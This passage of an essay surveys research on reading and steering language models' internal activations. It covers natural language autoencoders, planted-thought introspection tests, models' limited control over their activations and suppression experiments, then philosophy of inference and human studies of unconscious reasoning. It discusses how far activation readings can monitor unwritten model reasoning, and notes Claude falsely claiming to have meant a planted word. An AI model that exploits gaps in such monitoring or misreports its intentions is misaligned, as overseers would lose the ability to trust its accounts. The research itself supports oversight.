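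Zhang and Turner varied these starting descriptions in NLAs for a small Qwen model. In one version, every description ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Training removed that sentence in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild anything. In another version, the descriptions were deliberately false. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training evidently does little to remove false wording unless the wording is also useless for rebuilding.

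Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can score well even if part of it is false. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a related example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

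Šekrst and Geld apply the same caution to the reward experiment. They accept that the edited state influenced Claude's choice, but argue that this state could represent the instructions rather than a belief about what earns a reward. They are right that the experiment doesn't establish a belief. But it does show that the text did more than identify an activation, because changing what the text claimed about even numbers changed Claude's behaviour in the matching direction.

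### Can a verbalizer recover the steps of a sum?

If verbalizers reliably reveal reasoning, they should show how a model solves a maths problem in a single forward pass. In June 2026, researchers tested this with NLAs for three open models on about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which improved accuracy slightly. The researchers took the activation just before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the NLA's description of it.

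Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The table shows how often the descriptions met each standard on all 123. The NLA for Qwen2.5 7B did much worse.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
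| Hints at a way to reach it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Gives reasonably coherent working | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of a line through two points. It included the correct formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, but most descriptions were much less clear.

Even a good description might contain working that the verbalizer made up. If it can infer roughly what the problem was and what the model will answer, it can generate plausible steps to connect them. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as accurately as the real description did. The researchers also varied the price in a question about how many cans of soup someone could buy for a dollar. For all three NLAs, the average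 activation across these versions was closer to the original activation than the rebuilt one was, so the NLAs can't reliably track a detail as small as a price.

Interventions were not conclusive either. When asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest, so it seemed to explain the mistake. When the researchers edited this confusion out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6. But steering with edits made for other problems also produced the right answer 17% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without seeing the description.

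These models may do little unwritten reasoning on such problems, so NLAs for stronger models could do better. But more training of the same kind may not be enough. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The descriptions mentioned plausible methods more often early in the NLA's training than later, even though the rebuilding kept improving. Rewarding true claims about the text briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

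### What a model knows and why it acts

The results are better for identifying what information an activation contains. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what an essay writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't readily report.

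*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Descriptions from a verbalizer included the word at 14–27% of positions. This also weakens the objection that a verbalizer merely rewrites nearby text, although it might sometimes have guessed the word from the hints.

The results are worse when the question is why a model acted as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a piece of code for which Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The input names "max" and "min" had evidently misled it, because when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses.

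The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Opus did no better with an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, didn't help either. When a change did alter behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Opus could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't count against methods that change activations. It does suggest that reading activations is a poor substitute for testing what a model uses.

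### Checks before calling a reading a thought

Researchers can rule out many of these errors with a short series of checks:

1. Ask another model to write the same kind of description from the transcript alone. If its guess is just as good, the reading adds no evidence about what happened inside the model.
2. Look for the same content at nearby positions and with a different kind of tool. Two verbalizers trained on the same imagined thoughts are not independent witnesses.
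3. Run similar prompts in which the supposed thought should be absent, and count how often the reading appears anyway.
4. Change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Compare the result with the effect of an unrelated change of the same size.
5. Test each claim in the reading separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, and try to rule out more modest descriptions. To show that Claude believes it is being tested, for instance, researchers would need a case in which that belief and mere recognition of a familiar format lead to different behaviour.

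Under the broad answer, content identified by a reading that passes these checks can count as part of the model's reasoning if it contributed to an inference. The middle answer also requires the content to be accessible to the model. An NLA can't show that, because it may reveal information that the model can't readily report, such as an essay writer's native language. The narrow answer requires evidence that the model produced the content deliberately, so researchers would have to test what the model can control.

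## How much of its internal activity can a model control?

A transformer has no separate part that decides what the rest of the network should compute. Its weights and the text so far determine all its activations, so in a trivial sense the model controls them all. Researchers look for a more specific kind of control, like the kind people have when they plan a meal while washing up. They give a model an instruction or a goal about what to think, keep the text it writes the same, and check whether its activations change accordingly.

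### Noticing a planted thought

People often have to notice a thought before they can do anything about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests whether Claude models can notice a thought that a researcher has planted. The test measures awareness rather than control, because the researcher chooses the thought.

To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then told the model that half of the trials would include an injected thought, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then identified it correctly, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

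Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models falsely reported a thought.

When Lindsey injected the same patterns and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, the model didn't say yes any more often, which suggests that the injection doesn't simply make it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey also tested whether the pattern made the model more likely to talk about bread, and so to say yes because that let it mention bread. In this test, a model that detected nothing had to name a concept of its choice, so it could mention bread either way. It still detected the injection in 18% of trials. Opus 4.1 can therefore sometimes detect something unusual in its activations, but it usually doesn't.

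Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns purpose more directly. A user asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, and Lindsey wrote the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When the user asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the answer an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" as the model read the sentence, the model more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

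The model evidently uses its earlier activations when it judges whether it meant to say something. This is better than guessing from the text but still unreliable, because the model claimed to have intended a word that a researcher had chosen. Its claim to have done something on purpose is therefore weak evidence that it did.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

To test whether models can control their internal activity, Lindsey told them to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another version of the prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at each word of the sentence matched the pattern for "aquariums".

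The model's internal activity matched the concept of aquariums more closely when it was told to think about them than when it was told not to, though even then the match was slightly above its usual level. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the difference must come from the rest of the instruction. The difference was very similar when the prompts instead promised a reward or threatened a punishment for thinking about aquariums. Every model Lindsey tested showed the basic effect, including the less capable ones.

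Lindsey suggests a fairly simple explanation, in which attention carries words from the prompt forward fairly indiscriminately, and an instruction or a reward marks some of them as worth more attention. Models would need such a mechanism anyway to write about a topic on request. If so, a model that is thinking about aquariums is partly preparing to write about them.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the match with "aquariums" returns to its usual level by the final layer, so the thought has practically no effect on what the model writes. Lindsey suggests that more capable models may predict the next word with higher confidence, so that its signal overwhelms all others.

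Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested whether models could control their activations without being told what to think about. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They gave Llama and Qwen models a series of sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's activations for that sentence, measured along a direction the researchers had chosen. The model then had to produce activations that would receive a particular label.

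When the models could write their own sentences, they often succeeded in shifting their activations in the right direction, but they might have done so just by choosing suitable words. When they were given the sentence, they could still shift their activations that way, though by much less. The effect was close to zero in early layers and generally stronger in later layers and larger models.

Some directions were much easier to control than others. Models did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worst with directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in their activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small part of their activation space. Their control was also imprecise. When models wrote their own sentences, instructions to control one of the main directions of variation usually moved that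 direction less than instructions to control other directions did.

Lindsey objects that the labelled examples may have led the models to prepare similar sentences, in which case the shift in their activations was a by-product of that preparation. The aquarium test has the same weakness, as Lindsey acknowledges, although its prompt told the model to write only the sentence.

### How much does the instruction add?

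*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports a more detailed test using the J-lens. When Claude had to think about citrus fruits or work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, the readout contained "orange" or "seven". It also contained words such as "thinking" and "imagine", often at earlier layers, so it included the task as well as its result.

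Without an instruction, these words almost never appeared. But that comparison overstates the instruction's effect, because the prompt without it never mentioned the target. In further tests, the researchers varied what the prompt said about the target. The table shows how often the target reached the top of the readout in the fruit and arithmetic tasks.

| What the prompt does | How often the target tops the readout |
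|---|---|
| Leaves the target out | Almost never |
| Mentions it without any instruction | On most trials |
| Tells the model to concentrate on it | Somewhat more often than a mention alone |
| Tells the model not to think about it | About as often as a mention alone |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | Much less often than a mention alone, but more than with no mention |

Most of the effect of telling Claude to think about something therefore comes from mentioning it. This weakens the best example of unwritten reasoning that could count under the narrow answer. Claude worked out 3² − 2 after being told to, but the result might well have appeared without the instruction.

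The clearest sign of control in the table is that the target appears much less often when the prompt calls it irrelevant, even though the prompt still mentions it. Forbidding the model to think about the target is much less effective. A model that could simply choose its thoughts should do equally well with either wording.

Another experiment avoids the problem of mentioning the target. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it beforehand to predict the next word, it chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When they asked beforehand what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three places while Claude was still reading the passage. The question didn't contain the word "adjective", so Claude must have brought it to mind because the task required it. This shows that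 a goal can change what Claude represents even when nobody has told it to think about anything in particular.

Instructions also seem to affect only some of a model's representations. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-space. They then removed the J-space part of a probe and used what remained to check whether the rest of the activation also represented the code as Python. The instruction barely changed the probe's score, whereas real Python code raised it considerably. They found the same pattern when they told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, a noun was a verb, or a lowercase word was in capitals.

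Claude can hold two thoughts at once, within limits. When it was told to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, words for both often appeared at the same point in the readout of its internal activity. When the second task was arithmetic, the fruit and the answer almost never appeared together. The answer was among the top five words in the readout on 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the arithmetic to do.

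### White bears

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. They had to ring a bell whenever they thought of one, which happened more than once a minute on average. When then told to think of white bears, they did so more often than people given that instruction from the start, an effect called a rebound. A 2001 meta-analysis of controlled studies by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street found a small to moderate rebound that varied with the thought and with how researchers measured it.

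*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) summarises two explanations for why people who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it. One is that they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of the bear, and checking brings it to mind. The other is that they react against being told what not to think.

Gurnee and colleagues compare their results to the white-bear effect because telling Claude to ignore something leaves more of it in the readout than giving no instruction. The comparison holds only in part. Telling Claude not to think of something has about the same effect as mentioning it, so the mention alone could explain why the thought appears. A mention can't explain the rebound in Wegner's experiment, because both groups had heard about white bears. Claude's thoughts were also measured while it was trying to suppress them, whereas the rebound came afterwards.

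*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models. A concept was easiest to recover from a model's activations when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. Suppression therefore partly worked. A few attention heads occasionally responded more strongly to an instruction to suppress the concept than to a mention of it, but the models as a whole didn't.

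Distraction may change how much control a model has. *Don't Think of the White Bear* introduces 5,000 prompts that forbid a concept and then add distracting text of various kinds and lengths. It found that the forbidden concept can rebound, and that the strength and duration of the rebound depend on the model's family and size.

A model may also be unable to suppress a thought completely because it needs to represent the thought in order to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name a country that the description was not about. When they removed "France" from the earlier workspace layers, Claude became about five times as likely to wrongly answer "France". Removing it from the same layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked which country the description was about. Claude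 apparently needs to represent France in order to avoid saying it, much as people may have to keep the white bear in mind to check that they aren't thinking of it. However, nobody has shown that the same mechanism is behind avoiding a word and avoiding a thought.

### "Damn"

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the unexpected words in the readout included "bridge" and "damn."

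To see how common this was, they tried 40 concepts, mostly famous people, places and other named things. They tested both the finished model and the base model, which is the same network before Anthropic trained it to speak as the Assistant. Both models copied the sentence perfectly every time, and both almost always failed to suppress the concept. In the finished model, a word beginning with "fail" reached the top five words of the readout on 93% of trials, and "damn" did on 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. When the instruction was to think about the concept, these words never appeared in either model.

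The researchers tentatively call the words a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model was representing something about its own thinking. But they caution that they haven't shown that the failure caused the words, so we can't conclude that Claude noticed its failure and was annoyed. The instruction alone could have produced them. People who write about trying not to think of something usually describe failing, so a model might associate such instructions with failure even if it hadn't failed itself.

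The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models failed on almost every trial. A better test would remove "bridge" from the J-space while leaving the instruction in the prompt. If "damn" disappeared too, it would probably be a response to the intruding thought. If it remained, the instruction would be the more likely cause. Even if "damn" disappeared, that would show only that the model kept track of whether it was following the instruction, not that it felt annoyed.

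These words are uncontrolled, whatever causes them. Nobody asked Claude to assess its performance, and there is no sign that it did so on purpose.

### Access without control

A model can sometimes report content that it does not control. Planted thoughts show this most directly, because the model sometimes reports them correctly even though a researcher put them there. "Bridge" is a more natural example. Claude could presumably report it because it is in the J-space, but it stays there even when Claude is instructed to keep it out.

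The reverse case would be content that a model can change on instruction but can't report. The Python experiment could have revealed an example, but the instruction changed little outside the J-space. Ji-An and colleagues didn't find a clear one either, since the directions that models controlled best were generally those they could report best. An example may still turn up, because researchers have tested only a few kinds of content.

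In the table, "controlled" means that the content responds to an instruction, even if imperfectly. The character count that Claude uses to break lines is in the last cell because Claude uses it without bringing it into the J-space, and nobody has shown that Claude can change it on request.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Accessible** | "Orange", when the instruction is to concentrate on citrus fruits | "Bridge", when the instruction is not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge |
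| **Not accessible** | No clear example | The character count that Claude uses to decide where to break a line |

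## Must reasoning be done on purpose?

Models seem to have only limited control over what becomes active inside them. If reasoning has to be done on purpose, very little of a model's unwritten activity counts, which would favour the narrow answer. But people don't choose most of their thoughts either, and philosophers disagree about whether human reasoning is something a person does or something that happens to them.

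### Reasoning as an action

Suppose someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference rather than just one belief coming after another.

One belief can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. In an example that Boghossian takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Aline, drops a cup of coffee and comes to believe that their shirt is stained. Seeing Aline led to the belief about the shirt, but the person didn't infer one from the other. Even a more direct connection isn't enough for inference. Whenever a habitually depressed person thinks "I am having so much fun", they may immediately think that there is so much suffering in the world, but the fun isn't their reason for believing in the suffering.

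According to Boghossian, the missing requirement is that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Boghossian calls this the taking condition. On this view, a person reasons in order to work out what follows from things they already believe. The reasoning can be quick and effortless, as in the wet streets example, but it has to be conscious and voluntary. Boghossian doesn't deny that people also reason automatically and subconsciously, but the theory doesn't cover that kind of reasoning.

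The taking condition would explain why a mathematician who has claimed a proof needs to worry on learning that the evidence makes the conclusion only probable, while a scientist doesn't. They seem to differ in how they took the premises to support the conclusion. The condition would also explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even if the theorem follows from those axioms, someone who doesn't know the proof can't see that it does.

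*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) explains why this demanding notion of inference matters. When people infer something, they make the premise their reason for believing it. Others can then ask whether it was a good reason and hold them responsible for the answer. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people aren't responsible for it because they don't control it.

Boghossian excludes the "inferences" of machines because people hold at most the designers, builders or users responsible for them. This is a weak argument about machines, because it describes how people treat them and little of what happens inside them. A stronger argument is that inference requires control. A thinker who infers in Boghossian's sense could have done otherwise, and it is unclear whether a model that answers in a single forward pass could have.

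### The tortoise's objection

The taking condition faces an old problem. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, has a tortoise challenge Achilles to make it accept the conclusion of a simple argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

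The tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z follows. Achilles asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down. The tortoise then asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C, so Achilles needs D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand of these steps, and the tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

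Anyone who infers that the streets are wet may face the same regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing "if these premises are true, the streets are wet", that belief looks like another premise. The person would then have to take the enlarged set to support the conclusion, and so on without end.

One could reply that the extra belief stays in the background and isn't a premise. Boghossian objects that a background belief is one the conclusion doesn't rest on, and the theory was supposed to explain what it means for a conclusion to rest on something. The extra belief may also require concepts that some reasoners lack. A child playing hide-and-seek can see a friend's bicycle against a tree and work out that the friend wouldn't have left it there while hiding behind that tree, even if the child has no concept of a premise or a conclusion.

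Boghossian prefers to say that people infer by following rules, even rules they can't state. But this leads to a similar regress. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email immediately" seems to have to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that they must answer it, which is itself an inference. In 2012 Boghossian therefore decided that following a rule can't be explained in simpler terms. This stops the regress, but it leaves no way to say what must be true of a brain or a model for it to follow a rule.

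By 2018 Boghossian thought the regress had an answer. People don't have to infer that simple premises support a conclusion, because it strikes them as obvious. They also don't need a further inference to act on it. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right does so without another inference. Boghossian also allows the taking to be tacit. People who learned the steps for unlocking a phone go on following them while thinking about something else, and think about them explicitly again when the phone doesn't respond.

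This makes the theory more plausible for quick inferences but makes the taking condition much harder to test. If someone can take a premise to support a conclusion without noticing, we need another way to tell an inference from an association.

Wright (2012), who commented on Boghossian's original paper, concluded that philosophers should drop the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects it, arguing that it can't plausibly account for everything people know by inference. However, those who drop it have to explain why it seems irrational, or even impossible, to infer that the streets are wet while judging that this is a bad inference. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, considers this oddity central. The taking condition appears to explain it, though Hlobil thinks Boghossian's full account doesn't.

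### Following a rule without a further belief

The philosopher John Broome also thinks that reasoning is something people do, but he doesn't start from the taking condition. *Broome on Reasoning* (McHugh and Way, 2015) gives the main example from his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*. A person believes that it is raining and that if it is raining the snow will melt, and concludes that the snow will melt. According to Broome, the person operates on the contents of the two beliefs by following a rule, and the result is the content of a new belief.

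In *Comments on Boghossian*, Broome (2012) explains rule-following as a special kind of disposition. A person who follows a rule is disposed to respond in a certain way and for that response to seem right. "Seeming right" doesn't have to be a feeling, but it involves being open to correction. Someone who picks 54 at random has nothing to check, but someone who says that nine sixes are 54 would stop thinking so if they checked and got a different answer.

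The tortoise can't ask Achilles to write down a disposition as another premise, because a disposition isn't a statement. Broome grants that when people reason about what is true, this disposition may amount to an implicit belief that the premises support the conclusion. But in *Responses*, Broome (2016) argues that such a belief isn't what makes the process reasoning. Suppose you intend to raise money for famine relief, believe that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, and so decide to run one. The linking belief would be that if you raise the money, and a marathon is the best way to raise it, you run a marathon. That belief could just as well lead you to predict that you will run as to decide to run, so something else must have led you to a decision.

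Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a difficulty for any account of this kind. If the right answer is whatever seems right to the person following the rule, they can't make a mistake, so there is no rule to follow. Broome replies with the example of adding up a long column of numbers. An answer may seem right the first time, but the person might get a different one on a second attempt. By their own rule, the right answer is the one they would reach most often if they repeated the sum. This means a person can slip, or can consistently follow the wrong rule, and still be reasoning, though badly.

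### Thoughts that arrive by themselves

In *Mental ballistics*, Galen Strawson (2003) argues that far less of our mental life consists of actions. Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson accepts that people can set their minds to a problem, concentrate, and bring their attention back when it drifts. He thinks that after that they can only wait for something to come to mind. He describes even a decision as a "distinctively rational reflex", a phrase Wu quotes in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*.

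Strawson argues partly from how thinking feels. Seli replies that believing thoughts merely happen may make people experience them that way. Psychologists associate the sense of agency with an effect in which an action and its result seem closer together in time than they are. In one experiment, this effect was weaker in people who had read essays arguing against free will.

People can also feel that they did something on purpose when they didn't. Seli describes a 1999 study in which two people together moved a cursor around a screen of pictures. One secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture. The other was more likely to say they had intended a forced stop if they had heard the object's name just before it. Similarly, after Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's activations, Claude claimed to have meant the word.

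Strawson also argues that people don't control what they end up thinking. Someone planning a trip to Charing Cross can decide to consider the routes but can't decide which one will strike them as best. Seli replies that Strawson requires too much control. Strawson seems to count something as an action only if it is under direct control, which would exclude anything people bring about by doing something else. But people turn on lights on purpose by pressing switches. Seli adds that people don't have direct control even over the efforts of concentration that Strawson accepts as actions.

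In a 2009 essay, the philosopher of action Alfred Mele distinguished thinking of something on purpose from bringing it about on purpose that you think of it. If you try to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g" and succeed, you have brought it about on purpose that you thought of seven such animals. But if one of them was a goat, you didn't think of a goat on purpose, because to intend to think of a goat you would already have to be thinking of one.

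This removes much of the apparent conflict between Strawson and Boghossian. A person can work out on purpose whether the streets are wet without choosing the conclusion. The distinction also shows that the narrow answer needs careful wording, because hardly any human reasoning would qualify if every step had to be deliberate. If only the overall task has to be deliberate, deliberate reasoning can include steps that nobody chose, even ones that nobody writes down.

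Sometimes there isn't even an overall task. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Zachary Irving describes mind-wandering as unguided attention. Someone who is concentrating on a topic tends to notice when they drift from it and feels drawn back. A person whose mind is wandering has no topic to return to, even if many of their thoughts concern their plans.

Kalina Christoff, Irving and colleagues proposed in the same year that thought is spontaneous to the extent that nothing strongly constrains where it goes next. Deliberate control can constrain thought, but so can habits and strong emotions. Someone who keeps returning to an embarrassing memory hasn't chosen to, yet their thoughts aren't free to wander. Thoughts that aren't deliberate therefore include both those that drift and those that a person can't get away from.

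The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* accepts that an episode of mind-wandering isn't an action, but argues that each part of it is. On this account, the mind switches topic because of an unconscious decision to attend to something more relevant to the person's concerns. This is the reverse of Mele's example, in which the whole task is intentional but the individual thoughts aren't. It also uses the word "decision" loosely, since the person neither notices these switches nor could say why they happened.

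The philosopher Thomas Metzinger estimated in 2013 that people lack control over their own thinking for about two-thirds of their conscious lives, including dreams. Estimates like this depend partly on studies that interrupt people at random moments and ask whether they are thinking about something other than what they are doing. In a large study from 2010, people said yes about 47% of the time. Someone can deliberately plan dinner during a dull meeting, so this figure doesn't quite measure lost control.

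Even if Metzinger's estimate is right, uncontrolled thinking might include reasoning. Someone daydreaming about a picnic may suddenly realise that it can't be on Sunday, because the shop that sells the food will be closed. They weren't trying to work anything out, but the realisation is based on two facts and follows from them.

### Inferring without knowing why

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Susanna Siegel argues that people often infer without knowing what they are responding to. For example, someone waiting in a post office suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. They are responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling the packages, but they couldn't say so. Siegel counts this as an inference because the judgement can have better or worse grounds.

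In another of Siegel's examples, someone who usually likes pepperoni pizza stops after one slice and decides it is yucky. They are responding to the grease and salt, but also to the fact that a person they dislike loves pepperoni. That second reason is a poor one, and it makes the conclusion less well founded whether or not they know it influenced them.

Siegel distinguishes two ways of lacking self-knowledge here. You might not realise that you noticed the clerk's manner, or you might know that you noticed it but not that it led you to think the clerk kind. This shows that the middle answer is less strict than Boghossian's theory. The middle answer requires that a model can report "spider" and put it to other uses. Boghossian's conscious reasoners must also be able to become aware of why they reached their conclusion, so the model would have to be able to tell that it said "8" because the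 animal was a spider.

A defender of the taking condition could say that the person in the post office takes the clerk's manner to be a sign of kindness but can't become aware of doing so. Siegel doubts that this adds anything to saying that the person responded to the clerk's manner.

Siegel explains this kind of response mainly through contrasts. Suppose you look for your passport in three rooms and then come to believe that it isn't in the house. If the belief came after the search but wasn't a response to it, you didn't infer it. Or suppose you notice the sky getting dark and remember to buy lightbulbs, only because you associate darkness with light. You are responding to the concept of darkness, and any other thought about darkness could have had the same effect, whereas in inference you would be responding to the information that the sky is getting dark.

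These contrasts help, but they don't say what an inferential response is, and Siegel doesn't offer a definition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, do. They hold that a mind makes a basic inference when it moves from one thought to another under these conditions:

1. Both thoughts have parts arranged in a definite structure, as a sentence does and a picture doesn't.
2. The mind is built to follow a rule that applies to thoughts with that structure, whatever they are about.
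3. Nothing else, such as a distraction or a blow to the head, is responsible for the move.

Someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" will normally infer "Bertha is a cow", and would make the same kind of inference about a red car. The rule is part of how the mind works, so the thinker doesn't need to think of it, and the tortoise has no further premise to demand. The thinker also doesn't need to be conscious of the inference or make it deliberately.

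Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also propose a way to tell an inference from an association. If you learned that bananas were really red and that someone had been tricking you for years, you would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to evidence like that, because it weakens only when you repeatedly encounter one thing without the other.

They apply this to a student who endures a humiliating initiation and then likes the fraternity more. Merely associating the fraternity with the initiation should make the student like it less. The student seems to reason unconsciously that they aren't stupid, that only a stupid person would endure this for a mediocre group, and that the group must therefore be excellent. A 1964 study found that people with lowered self-esteem don't change their attitude in this way. Lowering self-esteem is rather like intervening on a model,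 since removing the premise "I'm not stupid" removes the conclusion.

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, explicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion makes an inference richer but isn't what makes it an inference. They imagine a logician who rejects the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", but whose mind still follows it. The logician makes the inference without endorsing it, while most people would endorse it by thinking "p, therefore q".

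In the 1860s the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception depends on unconscious inference. If you press on the outer corner of your eye, you see a patch of light on the side near your nose, because light that reaches that part of the retina normally comes from there. Knowing that your finger is the cause doesn't make the light disappear.

Few of the philosophers above would call this reasoning. Boghossian excludes it because people aren't responsible for what their visual systems do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum exclude the early stages of perception because the rules there aren't logical. Siegel sets aside inferences from states of early vision that can't justify a belief. So even those who think reasoning can be unconscious and involuntary don't count every useful computation as reasoning.

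### Experiments on unconscious reasoning

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw on a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. Then "p" flashed up for a twentieth of a second between two patterns that kept them from consciously seeing it. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" instead didn't make "p" easier to process, although the first statement had mentioned both. This difference fits a logical rule better than a simple association between "p" and "q".

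In another study they cite, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises faster and more accurately than whether it was believable. These participants could see everything and knew what the task was, so the result suggests that simple logic is automatic but doesn't show that people do it unconsciously.

In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues made the much stronger claim that people can unconsciously do arithmetic with several steps. They showed a calculation such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one of a participant's eyes while flashing bright patterns at the other, which can keep an image out of awareness for a second or more. Participants then read a visible number aloud, and were slightly faster when it was the answer to a hidden subtraction.

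Later work has cast doubt on this. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found mostly weak evidence for the effect. They also didn't find support for the original claim that it occurs for subtraction but not addition. They noted that another team had failed to replicate the result, and judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive.

David Shanks had pointed out a more general problem in 2017. Researchers in this field often test afterwards whether participants could see the hidden material and keep only those who score no better than chance. Some people who saw a little of it will score badly by luck, so the remaining group isn't wholly unaware.

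Research on unconscious decisions has also been hard to replicate. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had people read about four cars, each with twelve good or bad features. Those who spent the next four minutes solving anagrams chose the best car more often than those who spent the time thinking about the choice. The researchers suggested that people make complicated decisions better unconsciously. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no such advantage. Their analysis of earlier studies indicated that the positive results came from experiments with too few participants to be reliable.

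There is therefore little good evidence that people can reason through several steps, or weigh many considerations, without any conscious thought about the problem. Single, simple inferences look more plausible. These experiments are also a harder test than the question about legs, because they hide the premises themselves. Someone who reads "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" sees the whole question and could be unaware of at most the step in between. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite evidence that readers automatically draw simple logical inferences from what they read.

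Better experiments wouldn't settle the philosophical dispute. Even if they showed that people can subtract unconsciously, Boghossian could still say that people don't do it in the sense that makes them responsible for the result.

### Does the step through "spider" count?

The table applies these theories to the model that represented a spider and then answered "8".

| What reasoning requires | Does the step count? | What we would need to know about the model |
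|---|---|---|
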